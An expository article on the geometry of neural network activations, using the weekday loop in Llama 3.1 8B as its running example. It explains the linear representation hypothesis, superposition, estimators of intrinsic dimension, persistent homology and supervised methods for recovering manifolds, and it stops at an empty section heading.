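# The geometry of neural network activations at coarse and fine levels of description

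## Activation vectors, activation spaces and levels of description

A neural network is a sequence of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. A list of d numbers specifies a point in d-dimensional space, so the activations from many inputs form a cloud of points. Some inputs land close together in this cloud, some regions stay empty, and some groups of points fall along a line or a curve. The study of the cloud's shape is part of interpretability, the branch of AI research on what trained networks have learned and how they compute their outputs. It draws a good deal on neuroscience, where researchers treat the firing rates of many neurons at one moment as a single point, with one axis per neuron, as Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) explain in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding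 dimensionality of neural activity*.

The same cloud of activation vectors can be described in many ways, some using thousands of numbers and others only one or two, and researchers disagree about which descriptions capture how the network works. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) list directions, polytopes, circles, trees and general curved surfaces among the proposed forms, and note that there is no accepted theory of how meaning is organised in these spaces.

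### From a token to a point

Most of the work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. Every later step adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth it is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simplified formula for one step:

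r_{ℓ+1}(t) = r_ℓ(t) + Attn_ℓ(r_ℓ)_t + MLP_ℓ(r_ℓ(t))

Here r_ℓ(t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t. The attention term brings in information from other positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) term works on each position separately. Real models rescale the vector before each operation, and usually the MLP receives the stream after the attention output is added to it, but the additive form is the same. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token, and the model turns the scores into probabilities.

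An activation vector is the list of numbers at one such place for one token. Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so recording the stream once per layer for a ten-token question gives 320 activation vectors. To get a cloud of points, researchers fix a layer and a position, such as the last token, and run the model on many inputs, each of which contributes one point. The same word can give many different points because the attention terms mix in information from the text before it. For example, "Wednesday" in a shipping notice and "Wednesday" in a diary start from the same vector but become different as they pass through the layers.

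The activation space of a layer is the space of all vectors it could produce. A transformer has many such spaces, and a shape that appears at layer 2 may be absent at layer 28.

### Neurons, directions and dimensions

In an MLP layer, a matrix maps the stream to a list of values that is typically four times as long. A nonlinear function then acts on each value separately, and a second matrix maps the results back to the stream. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. If neuron j has the value n_j, the layer adds Σ n_j w_j to the stream, where w_j is neuron j's fixed vector. Each neuron therefore moves the stream along one line, by an amount that depends on the input.

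The 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons in this sense, though people often speak of them that way. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The stream therefore has no "privileged basis". The neurons do have one, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately and a rotation would change its effect. The argument about the stream does not quite hold in practice. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that individual coordinates are special in trained models, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, the standard algorithm for adjusting a network's weights.

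If the axes are mostly arbitrary, it makes sense to look at other directions. A direction is a vector of length one, and the dot product of an activation with it measures how far the activation extends in that direction. All the sums of multiples of a few directions form a subspace, so two different directions that aren't opposites give a plane. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a cloud of activations varies most and ranks them by the amount of variation.

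Flat subspaces describe some clouds of activation vectors badly. A bent wire extends through all three dimensions of a room, but one number, the distance along the wire, locates any point on it. The literature calls such low-dimensional and often curved sets manifolds, though nobody has verified that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that the word is partly convention and partly hope.

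Jazayeri and Ostojic distinguish a manifold's intrinsic dimension from its embedding dimension. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of continuous variables needed to locate a point on the manifold. The embedding dimension is the number of dimensions in the smallest flat space that contains the manifold. A ring has intrinsic dimension one, whether flat or warped, because an angle is enough to locate a point on it. Its embedding dimension is two if it is flat and three or more if it is warped. A spherical shell has intrinsic dimension two and an embedding dimension of at least three. Both differ from the ambient dimension, here 4,096, which is set by the network's design and does not depend on the shape of the cloud. Noisy data make both counts imprecise, and researchers commonly approximate the embedding dimension by the number of principal components that account for a chosen share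 of the variance, often 80%.

### Features and the linear representation hypothesis

Researchers describe what points in activation space stand for in terms of features. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) uses "feature" for any concept or relation in an input that researchers try to measure or change inside a network. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact definition, in which a feature is a function that assigns a short list of numbers to each input in some set and is active only on that set. For example, a weekday feature is active on text about weekdays and has no value on a soup recipe.

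The best-known proposal about how networks store features is the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) popularised the idea of features as directions in activation space. In symbols, an activation vector x is

x = Σ_i z_i a_i, with only a few z_i different from zero.

Each a_i is the direction of feature i and stays the same for all inputs. Each z_i is a number that measures how strongly feature i is present in a given input. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) adds that the z_i are never negative and that at most K of the M features are active at once. On this view the activation for "On Monday, she missed her train" might be a sum of a dozen terms, one for weekdays, one for travel, one for the past tense and so on, with many thousands of other features at zero.

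M can exceed d. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but if the directions may be slightly off, the number that fit grows exponentially with d. Superposition is the use of this extra room. It has a price. To read off feature j, take the dot product of x with a_j:

a_j · x = z_j + Σ_{i≠j} z_i (a_i · a_j)

The second term is interference from the other active features. If the dot product of any two different directions is at most δ in absolute value, and no z_i exceeds 1, the interference is at most Kδ. With K = 20 and δ = 0.05, the interference could be as large as the signal, though positive and negative terms would normally partly cancel. The hypothesis needs sparsity because, with hundreds of features active at once, interference could make the readings unreliable.

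The formula also doesn't specify which vector the rest of the network uses to read a feature. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the vector that represents a feature and the vector that reads it out can be almost perpendicular. For example, suppose the feature adds (1, 10) and the vector that reads it is (1, 0), which ignores the second coordinate because it contains a lot of other information. Their dot product is 1, as required, but the angle between them is about 84 degrees. If both vectors must have length close to 1, a dot product of 1 means that they point in nearly the same direction. The phrase "the direction of a feature" is therefore unambiguous only under this assumption about lengths, which people rarely state.

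Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, on which all features are directions, from a weak version, on which some are. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but hardly anything could count against the weak one. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that researchers state the model, layer, feature definition and dataset that each claim is about.

### Seven weekdays

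The running example comes from *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded activation vectors at layer 28. They then averaged the vectors separately for each correct answer, Monday through Sunday. The seven averages, called centroids, lie in calendar order around a loop, with Monday next to Tuesday and Sunday, and Thursday on the far side. Engels and colleagues had earlier found weekday circles in other models.

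The finest description of this loop in the residual stream is a table of 4,096 coordinates for each day, or 28,672 numbers in all. The table is complete, but a reader can learn almost nothing from it because the calendar order is spread over all its columns. A lower-level description would list the MLP neurons and attention outputs that added up to these coordinates.

Two directions do much better. Let μ be the average of the seven centroids and let e₁ and e₂ span the plane in which the loop is widest. In the ideal case of a flat, even circle of radius r, the centroid of day d (counting Monday as 0) is

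c_d = μ + r cos(2πd/7) e₁ + r sin(2πd/7) e₂

Once μ, e₁ and e₂ are known, fourteen numbers are enough to locate the seven days, two for each day. Both directions are needed. Tuesday and Sunday have the same value along e₁, because both are one step from Monday, and they differ only along e₂. The choice of e₁ and e₂ is also arbitrary, since any rotation of them within the plane works equally well, so there is no reason to expect e₁ to have a meaning of its own.

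The most compact description is a single angle, θ = 2πd/7. Each day forward is a turn of about 51 degrees, so adding four days takes four such turns. The angle leaves out the radius and everything outside the plane, including any other information the activation holds about the question. Real loops are less regular than the formula implies. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured gaps between neighbouring days that range from 44 to 60 degrees on one set of prompts. They also dispute that the model uses the angles between the days. Strictly, the intrinsic dimension of one belongs to the curve a researcher draws through the seven isolated points, not to the points themselves.

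Engels and colleagues split the linear representation hypothesis into a claim that each feature lies along a single line and a claim that activations are sparse sums of features. The loop contradicts the first claim but is compatible with the second. It is also "linear" in the sense that it lies in a small flat subspace, which is one reason the word causes so much confusion. Bhalla and colleagues generalise the hypothesis by writing an activation as a sum of points, x = Σ f_i(m_i), where m_i is a position on the i-th of many manifolds and only a few manifolds take part at a time. If every manifold is a straight ray, this reduces to the original formula. In this general form, superposition means that the embedding dimensions of all the manifolds add up to more than d.

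### Three meanings of "level"

Papers about coarse and fine descriptions use "level" and "scale" for at least three different things.

Sometimes they mean distance within the cloud. At large distances, all weekday activations form one clump among the clumps for other words. At about the size of the loop, they form seven groups, one for each day, and at smaller distances each group is a scatter of points from individual sentences. The groups may not be cleanly separated. Gupta and colleagues found that, in web text ending in a weekday, points for the same day scatter by 0.65 of the loop's radius, while neighbouring days are 0.90 of the radius apart. Most of that scatter comes from context that shifts all seven days together, and it fell to 0.23 after they subtracted the shared shift. An estimate of dimension for the same network can therefore change with the distance at which it is measured.

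"Coarse" and "fine" can also describe the vocabulary used to sort the points. The same points can be sorted into "calendar word", "weekend" or "Saturday". *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "scientist" feature that splits into Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer when the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (a tool that learns a list of directions from the activations) grows. Finer words do not necessarily correspond to shorter distances. A shorter description is not necessarily coarser, either. The single angle uses far fewer numbers than the table of 4,096 columns and still distinguishes all seven days, while "weekend or not" merges them into two groups.

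The third meaning comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 separated three kinds of question about any information-processing system. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why, which for the weekday questions is addition modulo seven. The algorithmic level concerns the representation and the procedure. The model could turn an angle, look the answer up in a stored table, or add ordinary numbers and subtract seven when needed, and finding a loop does not show which procedure it uses. The implementation level concerns the parts that carry out the procedure, here particular weights, neurons and attention heads. These levels differ in the question they answer, so a description of the algorithm can be very detailed and a description of the hardware very rough. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an introduction to this research by the interpretability company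 Goodfire, cites Marr for its own division into representation, computation and behaviour, which does not match his levels one to one.

Greenspan and colleagues expect a network to have several scales, such as context length or the ranking of directions by variance, rather than a single correct one. They regard the relation between these scales as an open problem.

### What a description has to do

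In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. For the weekday questions, Wurgaft and colleagues define behaviour as the probabilities the model gives the seven day names, plus the combined probability of everything else. A picture of a loop does not meet the standard for understanding, but a description by angle gives a testable prediction. If we change the angle from Tuesday's to Wednesday's and leave the rest of the activation alone, probability should move from "Tuesday" to "Wednesday".

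The description should also hold when the resolution changes. Greenspan and colleagues want to borrow this requirement from physics, along with limits on how much the discarded detail can matter. The calendar order, for example, should remain if a researcher keeps sixty-four principal components instead of two, or averages over a different set of sentences. If the order disappears, it was a product of the original settings.

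Describing the days of the week as angles around a loop also has to work better than simpler alternatives. A smooth closed curve can pass through any seven points in any order, so fitting one is not evidence for this description. The order of the days is better evidence, because Gupta and colleagues checked that the shortest of the 360 distinct round trips through the seven points visits them in calendar order. But a list of seven separate states, with no angle, accounts for the seven days just as well. The angle is worth including only if it predicts something more, such as what the model will do with an activation halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday.

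## Measuring the dimension and topology of a cloud of activations

Researchers found the weekday loop in activations they had already sorted by day. Other measurements take a list of activation vectors without labels and return a dimension, or a count of loops and holes, so researchers can apply them to a whole layer without first deciding which concepts to look for.

### Counting directions of spread

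PCA gives one number for each principal component, the variance of the cloud along it. These numbers are the eigenvalues λ_i of the cloud's covariance matrix. The participation ratio condenses them into a single value:

PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is D. Adding a tiny eigenvalue hardly changes the ratio but raises the count of nonzero eigenvalues by one. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes the ratio as a soft count and notes that a number of leading components equal to the ratio typically accounts for 70 to 80% of the variance. The ratio is therefore a rough measure of embedding dimension.

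A circle of radius r has variance r²/2 along each of two axes, so its participation ratio is (r²)² / (2 · r⁴/4) = 2. Now suppose a closed curve goes around once in one plane, twice in a second plane, and so on up to ten times in a tenth plane, always with the same radius. Its participation ratio is 20, although one angle is still enough to locate any point on it.

### Comparing the two nearest neighbours

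To recover the single angle, we have to look at the cloud locally. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, use only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The idea is that the volume of a ball grows as the d-th power of its radius, where d is the intrinsic dimension. Draw a ball around a point that just reaches its second neighbour. If the density is constant inside, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball, and the chance that it lies within r₂/t of the centre is (1/t)^d. So

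P(r₂/r₁ > t) = t^(−d), for t ≥ 1.

The density has dropped out, which is the main attraction of the method. Differentiating gives the probability density of the ratio, d · t^(−d−1). For N points, treated as independent, the log-likelihood is N ln d − (d + 1) Σ ln(r₂/r₁), and its maximum is at

d = N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁).

The median ratio is 2 in one dimension, 1.41 in two and only 1.035 in twenty, so estimates of high dimensions depend on very small differences between distances. Instead of using this formula, Facco and colleagues fit a straight line to the cumulative distribution of the ratios, leaving out the 10% of points with the largest ratios. Their method estimated a dimension of 13.91 for 2,500 points from a 14-dimensional cube, and 2.01 for a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three dimensions.

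For points scattered at random around a circle, the estimated intrinsic dimension is close to 1, because the short arc between a point and its second neighbour is almost straight. The participation ratio of 2 is also correct, because it approximates the circle's embedding dimension. Jazayeri and Ostojic recommend using both dimensions to work out what a population of neurons computes.

The method assumes that points are scattered randomly, with roughly constant density and negligible curvature out to the second neighbour. Seven evenly spaced weekday centroids violate the first assumption. Each day's two nearest neighbours are equally far away, so the logarithm of the ratio of their distances is always zero and the formula divides by zero.

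### Why the answer changes with distance

Suppose 10,000 random points lie on a circle of radius 1 in a 100-dimensional space, and independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 is added to every coordinate. The noise moves each point by about 0.01, so two points that started at the same spot end up about 0.014 apart. Before the noise is added, successive points along the circle are only 0.0006 apart on average. Each point therefore has about 45 others within 0.014 of it along the curve, and the noise largely determines which of them is nearest.

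Using more distant neighbours gives a different estimate of dimension. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) uses an estimator called GRIDE, which compares the distances rₖ and r₂ₖ from a point to its k-th and 2k-th neighbours. GRIDE fits the dimension d to the full distribution of the ratios r₂ₖ/rₖ, but a simpler calculation shows the principle. Doubling the number of neighbours doubles the volume, so 2 = (r₂ₖ/rₖ)^d, and d = ln 2 / ln(r₂ₖ/rₖ). For the noisy circle, this gives roughly the following results.

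| Neighbours compared | Typical distances | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | both about 0.013 | above 20 |
| 20th and 40th | 0.016 and 0.019 | between 3 and 4 |
| 200th and 400th | 0.064 and 0.126 | 1.0 |
| 4,000th and 8,000th | 1.18 and 1.90 | 1.4 |

The last estimate rises again because the straight-line distance between two points on the circle grows more slowly than the arc between them. The participation ratio stays at 2.00, since the noise adds only 0.0001 to a total variance of 1.

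Subsampling produces the same curve. If we keep 20 of the 10,000 points, the average spacing is 0.31, far larger than the noise, and the two-nearest-neighbour estimate is close to 1. An estimate from 20 points is unreliable, so Facco and colleagues divide the data into many groups of equal size and average the estimates. They repeat this with other group sizes and look for a plateau, a range of sizes over which the average stays roughly constant. With 50,000 points on a plane and slight noise in 20 further directions, they found a plateau at 2 for groups of about 1,000. Larger groups gave higher values as the noise began to affect the estimate, and very small groups gave values near 1, because any two points lie on a line.

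Dehghani (2026), in *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?*, compares this kind of dependence to the measured length of Britain's coastline, which depends on both the coast and the ruler. A dimension reported without a neighbourhood size and a number of points is likewise incomplete.

### Loops and holes

A circle and a straight line both have intrinsic dimension one, but they differ in topology. Topology describes the properties of a shape that survive bending and stretching, such as the number of separate pieces, loops and enclosed cavities. Persistent homology counts these features in a cloud of points across all distance scales.

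Seven equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1, an idealised version of the weekday centroids, are enough to show how it works. Choose a threshold distance, join every pair of points no further apart than the threshold, and fill in every triangle whose three sides are present. (Larger groups get solid pieces by the same rule.) Then raise the threshold from zero:

- Below 0.87 there are no edges, only seven separate pieces.
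- At 0.87 each day joins the next. The seven pieces become one, and the edges form a loop with nothing inside it.
- At 1.56 days two steps apart join up, and triangles such as Monday–Tuesday–Wednesday fill in. These make a band around the circle but leave the centre open. The sides of a triangle that surrounds the centre must cover seven steps between them, and three sides of at most two steps cover only six.
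- At 1.95 days three steps apart join up. Monday–Wednesday–Friday is now a filled triangle that covers the centre, and the loop disappears.

The loop thus lasts from 0.87 to 1.95. Researchers usually take a long lifetime as a sign of a real hole and a short one as an accident of sampling, but lifetimes are sensitive to gaps, stray points and noise. If the largest gap between neighbouring days were 60 degrees, the widest that Gupta and colleagues measured, the loop would not appear until 1.00. One stray point at the centre would end the original loop at 1.00, because it would form a filled triangle with every pair of neighbouring days. If noise in many dimensions moved each point by about 1, the radius of the circle, it would add about 2 to every squared distance. The loop would then last from 1.66 to 2.41, and the ratio of death to birth would drop from 2.25 to 1.45.

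Deciding how long a lifetime must be to count as evidence of a loop requires null models, which here are clouds that lack a loop but are otherwise similar. Persistent homology also does not use the names of the days, so a ring that ran Monday, Thursday, Tuesday would give the same result as one in calendar order.

### Layer profiles in language models

Most published measurements on transformers are of dimension, usually estimated at every layer and plotted as a profile. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) did this in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, mainly for models of proteins and images. In the ESM-2 protein models, the two-nearest-neighbour estimate peaked in the first third of the network, at about 20, 25 and 32 for models with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. It then fell to between 5 and 7 for most of the remaining layers and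 rose again at the end. Proteins with a distant common ancestor were most often close neighbours in the low-dimensional layers after the peak. Valeriani and colleagues concluded that the network first expands its data and then compresses it into a form organised by meaning. In their preliminary work on text, Llama 2 70B had a messier profile, with three peaks on film-review sentences, but again the sentences sorted best by sentiment at the first minimum.

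Cheng and colleagues came to a different conclusion about language models. They ran five models of about 7 billion parameters (OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral) on 20-token passages and recorded the last token's activations at each layer. The activations had a dimension in the tens at every layer, within a space of 4,096 dimensions. The dimension peaked between about layer 7 and layer 20 of 32 in most models, and later in OPT. Within the peak, small classifiers trained on the activations reached or came close to their best accuracy on grammar and meaning, while information about sentence length faded. Cheng and colleagues therefore interpret the peak as the point where a model first completes an abstract analysis of its input. They suggest that their conclusion may differ from that of Valeriani and colleagues because the latter averaged over all tokens and judged meaning by nearest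 neighbours.

Two controls suggest that the peak is related to language. Shuffling the words of the corpus flattened the profile, and untrained models had no peak. Models whose peak began earlier also predicted text better (a rank correlation of 0.65 between onset and average prediction error), although the sample was only fifteen combinations of model and corpus. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, found that a layer's dimension corresponds closely to how well its activations predict human brain responses to language.

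Later work extended the profile to more models. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025), which covers both synthetic and real datasets, reports dimensions of 5 to 38 in models with 768 to 4,096 coordinates. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a peak of about 19 to 22 in all six of its models, whose spaces have 768 to 2,048 coordinates. A single value per layer can hide local variation, however. *Less is More* (2025) applied the two-nearest-neighbour method separately to different regions of a model's activation space and found that their dimensions differ.

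The most carefully controlled comparison of inputs comes from Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*. They gave six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters pairs of sentences that differed only in whether "and" or "that" joined the clauses. "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting" puts two clauses side by side, while replacing "and" with "that" nests the second inside the first. The nested sentences had a higher dimension from around the peak onwards in nearly every model. Sentences with a clause in the middle ("The potters that the politicians advised were waiting") also had a higher dimension than versions with the clause at the end, but only up to the peak, and in four of the six models the order then reversed. Ambiguous sentences had only a slightly higher dimension than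 unambiguous ones. Absolute values largely followed input length, so only differences between matched sentences are informative.

### Can the dimension really rise?

Schulte and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that these profiles do not measure intrinsic dimension. Nearly every layer of a network is a Lipschitz map, which stretches distances by no more than some fixed factor. Such a map cannot raise dimension, for example by turning a curve into a surface, so the true dimension can only stay the same or fall from layer to layer. But the measured dimension rises in the early layers of almost every network tested.

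The proof is about dimension in the limit of vanishingly small distances, but the estimators work at the distances between data points. If 1,000 points lie on a strip 1 unit long and 0.0001 wide, neighbours are about 0.001 apart, ten times the width of the strip, so the estimate is 1. If a layer then multiplies the width by 10,000, the strip becomes a square and the estimate rises to 2. The true dimension is 2 in both cases, but the rise reflects a real change at the distances the data can resolve.

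The argument also has a gap for language models. It requires each activation vector to depend only on the corresponding vector one layer earlier. Through attention, the last token's vector also depends on the vectors of all the earlier tokens, so its cloud can gain dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer avoid this problem with a separate result for text. There are only countably many finite strings of tokens, and a countable set of points has dimension zero, so the true dimension is zero at every layer. For text, therefore, only a dimension measured at a stated distance can be informative.

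They propose instead that the profiles follow how evenly variance is spread over directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, an entropy computed from the eigenvalues rose and fell through the layers much as the GRIDE estimate did. Chun and colleagues saw the participation ratio rise towards the middle layers of Llama 3 and fall afterwards. If the proposal is right, the local estimates add less to the global ones than one would expect from their name.

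### When the vocabulary changes the answer

Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, found a more practical problem. They used GRIDE with the 128th neighbour to estimate the dimension of last-token activations for 10,000 passages in Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model. Passages that ended in nouns had a clearly higher dimension than passages that ended in prepositions. When they matched the two sets, so that each had 25 different final words and 400 passages per word, the prepositions had the higher dimension.

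Activations for the same word in different contexts tend to cluster together. With N passages and n different final words, there are N/n passages per word. If k is smaller than N/n, all k neighbours can come from the same word, and the estimate measures how that word's activations vary with context. If k/2 is at least N/n, both neighbours that GRIDE compares must belong to other words, and the estimate measures how the words are arranged. The unmatched comparison had over 2,600 nouns, with fewer than four passages each on average, and 43 prepositions, with about 230 each. So the noun estimate mostly reflected differences between words, while the preposition estimate mostly reflected differences within a word.

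Osman and colleagues tested this with eleven sets of passages, ranging from a single repeated noun to 10,000 different ones, and six values of k from 16 to 512. When plotted against k divided by N/n, all six curves overlapped and began to rise at 1, as the counting argument predicts without any fitted parameters. The pattern also held in seven other models. It is less clear in the last layers, where only 20 to 40% of a point's closest neighbours end in the same word for the most varied sets.

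This weakens any comparison between datasets with different vocabularies, but it affects the main results on language less. Shuffling a corpus leaves the frequency of each word unchanged, so the number of distinct final words cannot easily explain the flat profile that Cheng and colleagues found. The nested and flat sentences of Baroni and colleagues end in the same kinds of words.

### Other ways to get a wrong number

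A small sample lowers the participation ratio. When all of a network's coordinates are available, the formula that Chun and colleagues derive reduces approximately to

1/PR_measured ≈ 1/P + 1/PR_true,

where P is the number of inputs. A cloud with a true ratio of 200 yields about 67 from 100 inputs and 167 from 1,000. The bias comes from terms in the calculation that pair an input with itself, and their corrected estimator leaves those terms out. When they used only a tenth of 483 sentences per language in Llama 3, the uncorrected ratio was much too low at every layer, though the shape of the profile survived.

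Nearest-neighbour methods also underestimate high dimensions, and Schulte and Rügamer show that the shortfall grows steeply with the true dimension. This could explain some of the agreement on values around 20 in models of very different sizes. Noise, in contrast, raises the estimates. On simulated data with a known dimension, Chun and colleagues found that the two-nearest-neighbour method gave far too high a value under moderate noise, while a local version of their corrected ratio was close to the true value.

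Uneven density affects the dimension estimate most when it varies within a neighbourhood, as when a dataset contains near-duplicates. In 20 dimensions the average of ln(r₂/r₁) is 0.05. If one point in a hundred has a near-copy a thousand times closer than its second-nearest neighbour, the average rises to about 0.12 and the estimate falls to about 8. Dropping the largest ratios, as Facco and colleagues do, guards against this. Comparing more distant neighbours also helps, because a single near-copy hardly affects the distance to the 20th or 40th neighbour. However, the density then has to be roughly constant over a larger region.

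Outlier dimensions can distort estimates of dimension in transformers, where a few coordinates of the residual stream can be far larger than the rest. Suppose 4,095 coordinates vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 and one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100. The participation ratio is about 2, but it would be 4,096 if all the coordinates had the same standard deviation. The large coordinate also dominates the distances between points, so it affects which points are nearest neighbours. Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance removes the effect, but it also discards whatever the large coordinate contributed to the computation.

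A ring of weekdays, a ring of colours and a line of temperatures all have intrinsic dimension one, so even an accurate estimate of dimension does not identify what the network represents. Dimension also has no fixed relationship to performance. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the participation ratio in the final layer of 52 image classifiers and found that more accurate models had higher values, with a correlation of 0.67 on the ImageNet test images after allowing for model size. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* reports the opposite tendency in Llama models, where better performance went with a lower nearest-neighbour dimension in the last layer. To find out which property of the input varies along a curve, researchers need labels and a way of fitting the curve.

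## Recovering the curve or surface on which a concept lies

When researchers know the concept, they usually start from a template, a sentence with a slot for its value. Gupta and colleagues put each day of the week into twenty templates such as "On {day}, she missed her train", recorded activation vectors from Llama 3.1 8B, and averaged the vectors for each day to get seven centroids. Every day appears in the same twenty templates, so the differences between centroids come from the day, not from the rest of the text. A periodic cubic spline through the centroids in calendar order then gives the loop. It has seven cubic pieces, one between each pair of neighbouring days, with matching slopes and curvatures where they meet.

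Researchers often run PCA before fitting the spline, to reduce thousands of coordinates to a few, but the directions of largest variance may have little to do with the concept. Gupta and colleagues ran PCA on activations for "It was {time} on {day}", using 22 clock times. The first component tracked the time, and the weekday ring lay in the second and third. Keeping only the top two components would have lost one of the ring's two dimensions. Averaging each day's activations over the clock times before running PCA removes most of this problem.

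The spline also passes through positions between the days, where there are no data. Engels and colleagues reported that times of day move a weekday's activation towards the neighbouring day, which would give those positions a meaning. Gupta and colleagues also found such shifts, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. So far, the arcs between the weekday centroids are therefore only interpolation.

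### Three methods that use labels

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, start from a guess about the shape. Their method takes activations xᵢ, a numerical label yᵢ for each, and a distance function d that defines the proposed shape. It finds the matrix W that minimises

Σ_{i<j} ( ‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)² )²

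where W usually projects to three dimensions. If the guess for weekdays is an even circle, d is the straight-line distance between two days on it. If the guess is seven unordered clusters, all the distances are equal. The method returns the projection and a score called stress, which is the sum of squared errors in the projected distances divided by the sum of squared proposed distances. Tiblias and colleagues compute stress on held-out inputs, because a matrix with thousands of columns can force a small training set into almost any shape.

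*Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields* (Yocum, Allen and colleagues, 2026) introduced linear field probing, which assigns a vector in activation space to every value of the concept. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Llama 3.2 1B. The prompts were long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the label was the distribution's mean, which took nine values from 300 to 700. The classifier has one vector w_μ for each mean μ and turns the nine dot products w_μ · x with the activation x into probabilities. Training minimises cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct mean.

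Among the nine vectors, those for neighbouring means pointed in similar directions, and interpolating between the vectors for other means approximated the vector for 350 well. A classifier trained to tell 300 from 350 worked on nearby pairs of means but did worse on pairs further away, which indicates a curve rather than one straight direction. The vectors describe how to read the mean from an activation, which can differ greatly from where the activations lie, as with the feature (1, 10) and its readout vector (1, 0). Yocum and colleagues prove that the arrangement of the readout vectors determines which functions of the concept a linear readout can compute.

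Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, recovers both the readout and the curve itself. The Manifold Probe takes activations xᵢ with concept values zᵢ and looks for a function f of the value that a linear function of the activation can match. It minimises

Σᵢ ( f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b )² + λ_w ‖w‖² + λ_f ∫ f″(z)² dz

The second term penalises large readout vectors and the third penalises wiggly functions. Since f = 0 and w = 0 would fit perfectly, f must have mean zero and variance one over the data. After finding f₁, the method searches for f₂ in the same way, with the added condition that it is uncorrelated with f₁, and so on. A regression of the activations on each f_k then gives a direction u_k, and the estimated curve is

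φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + … + u_d f_d(z).

For an ideal weekday circle of radius r, the method would find f₁ = √2 cos(2πd/7) and f₂ = √2 sin(2πd/7), with u₁ = (r/√2) e₁ and u₂ = (r/√2) e₂. The sum f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ gives back the formula for the circle. For fixed penalties, the problem reduces to an eigenvalue calculation, so the method cannot stop at a poor local solution.

| Method | Input besides the activations | What it minimises | Output |
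|---|---|---|---|
| Centroids and spline | A value for each input, and the order of the values | Nothing beyond averaging and interpolation | A curve through the centroids |
| Supervised multidimensional scaling | A numerical value for each input, and a proposed distance | Mismatch between projected and proposed distances | A projection and a stress score |
| Linear field probing | One of a set of values for each input | Classification error | A readout vector for each value |
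| Manifold Probe | A value for each input, and a family of smooth functions | Mismatch between a function of the value and a linear readout | Functions of the value, a curve or surface, and a map onto its subspace |

The Manifold Probe needs many examples relative to the number of coordinates, perhaps tens of thousands for the largest models. Modell suggests running PCA first when the dataset is smaller. The method also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the input, which templates guarantee but real datasets do not. If the older titles in a collection were mostly books and the newer ones mostly songs, a curve for release date would partly reflect the difference between books and songs.

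### The shapes found so far

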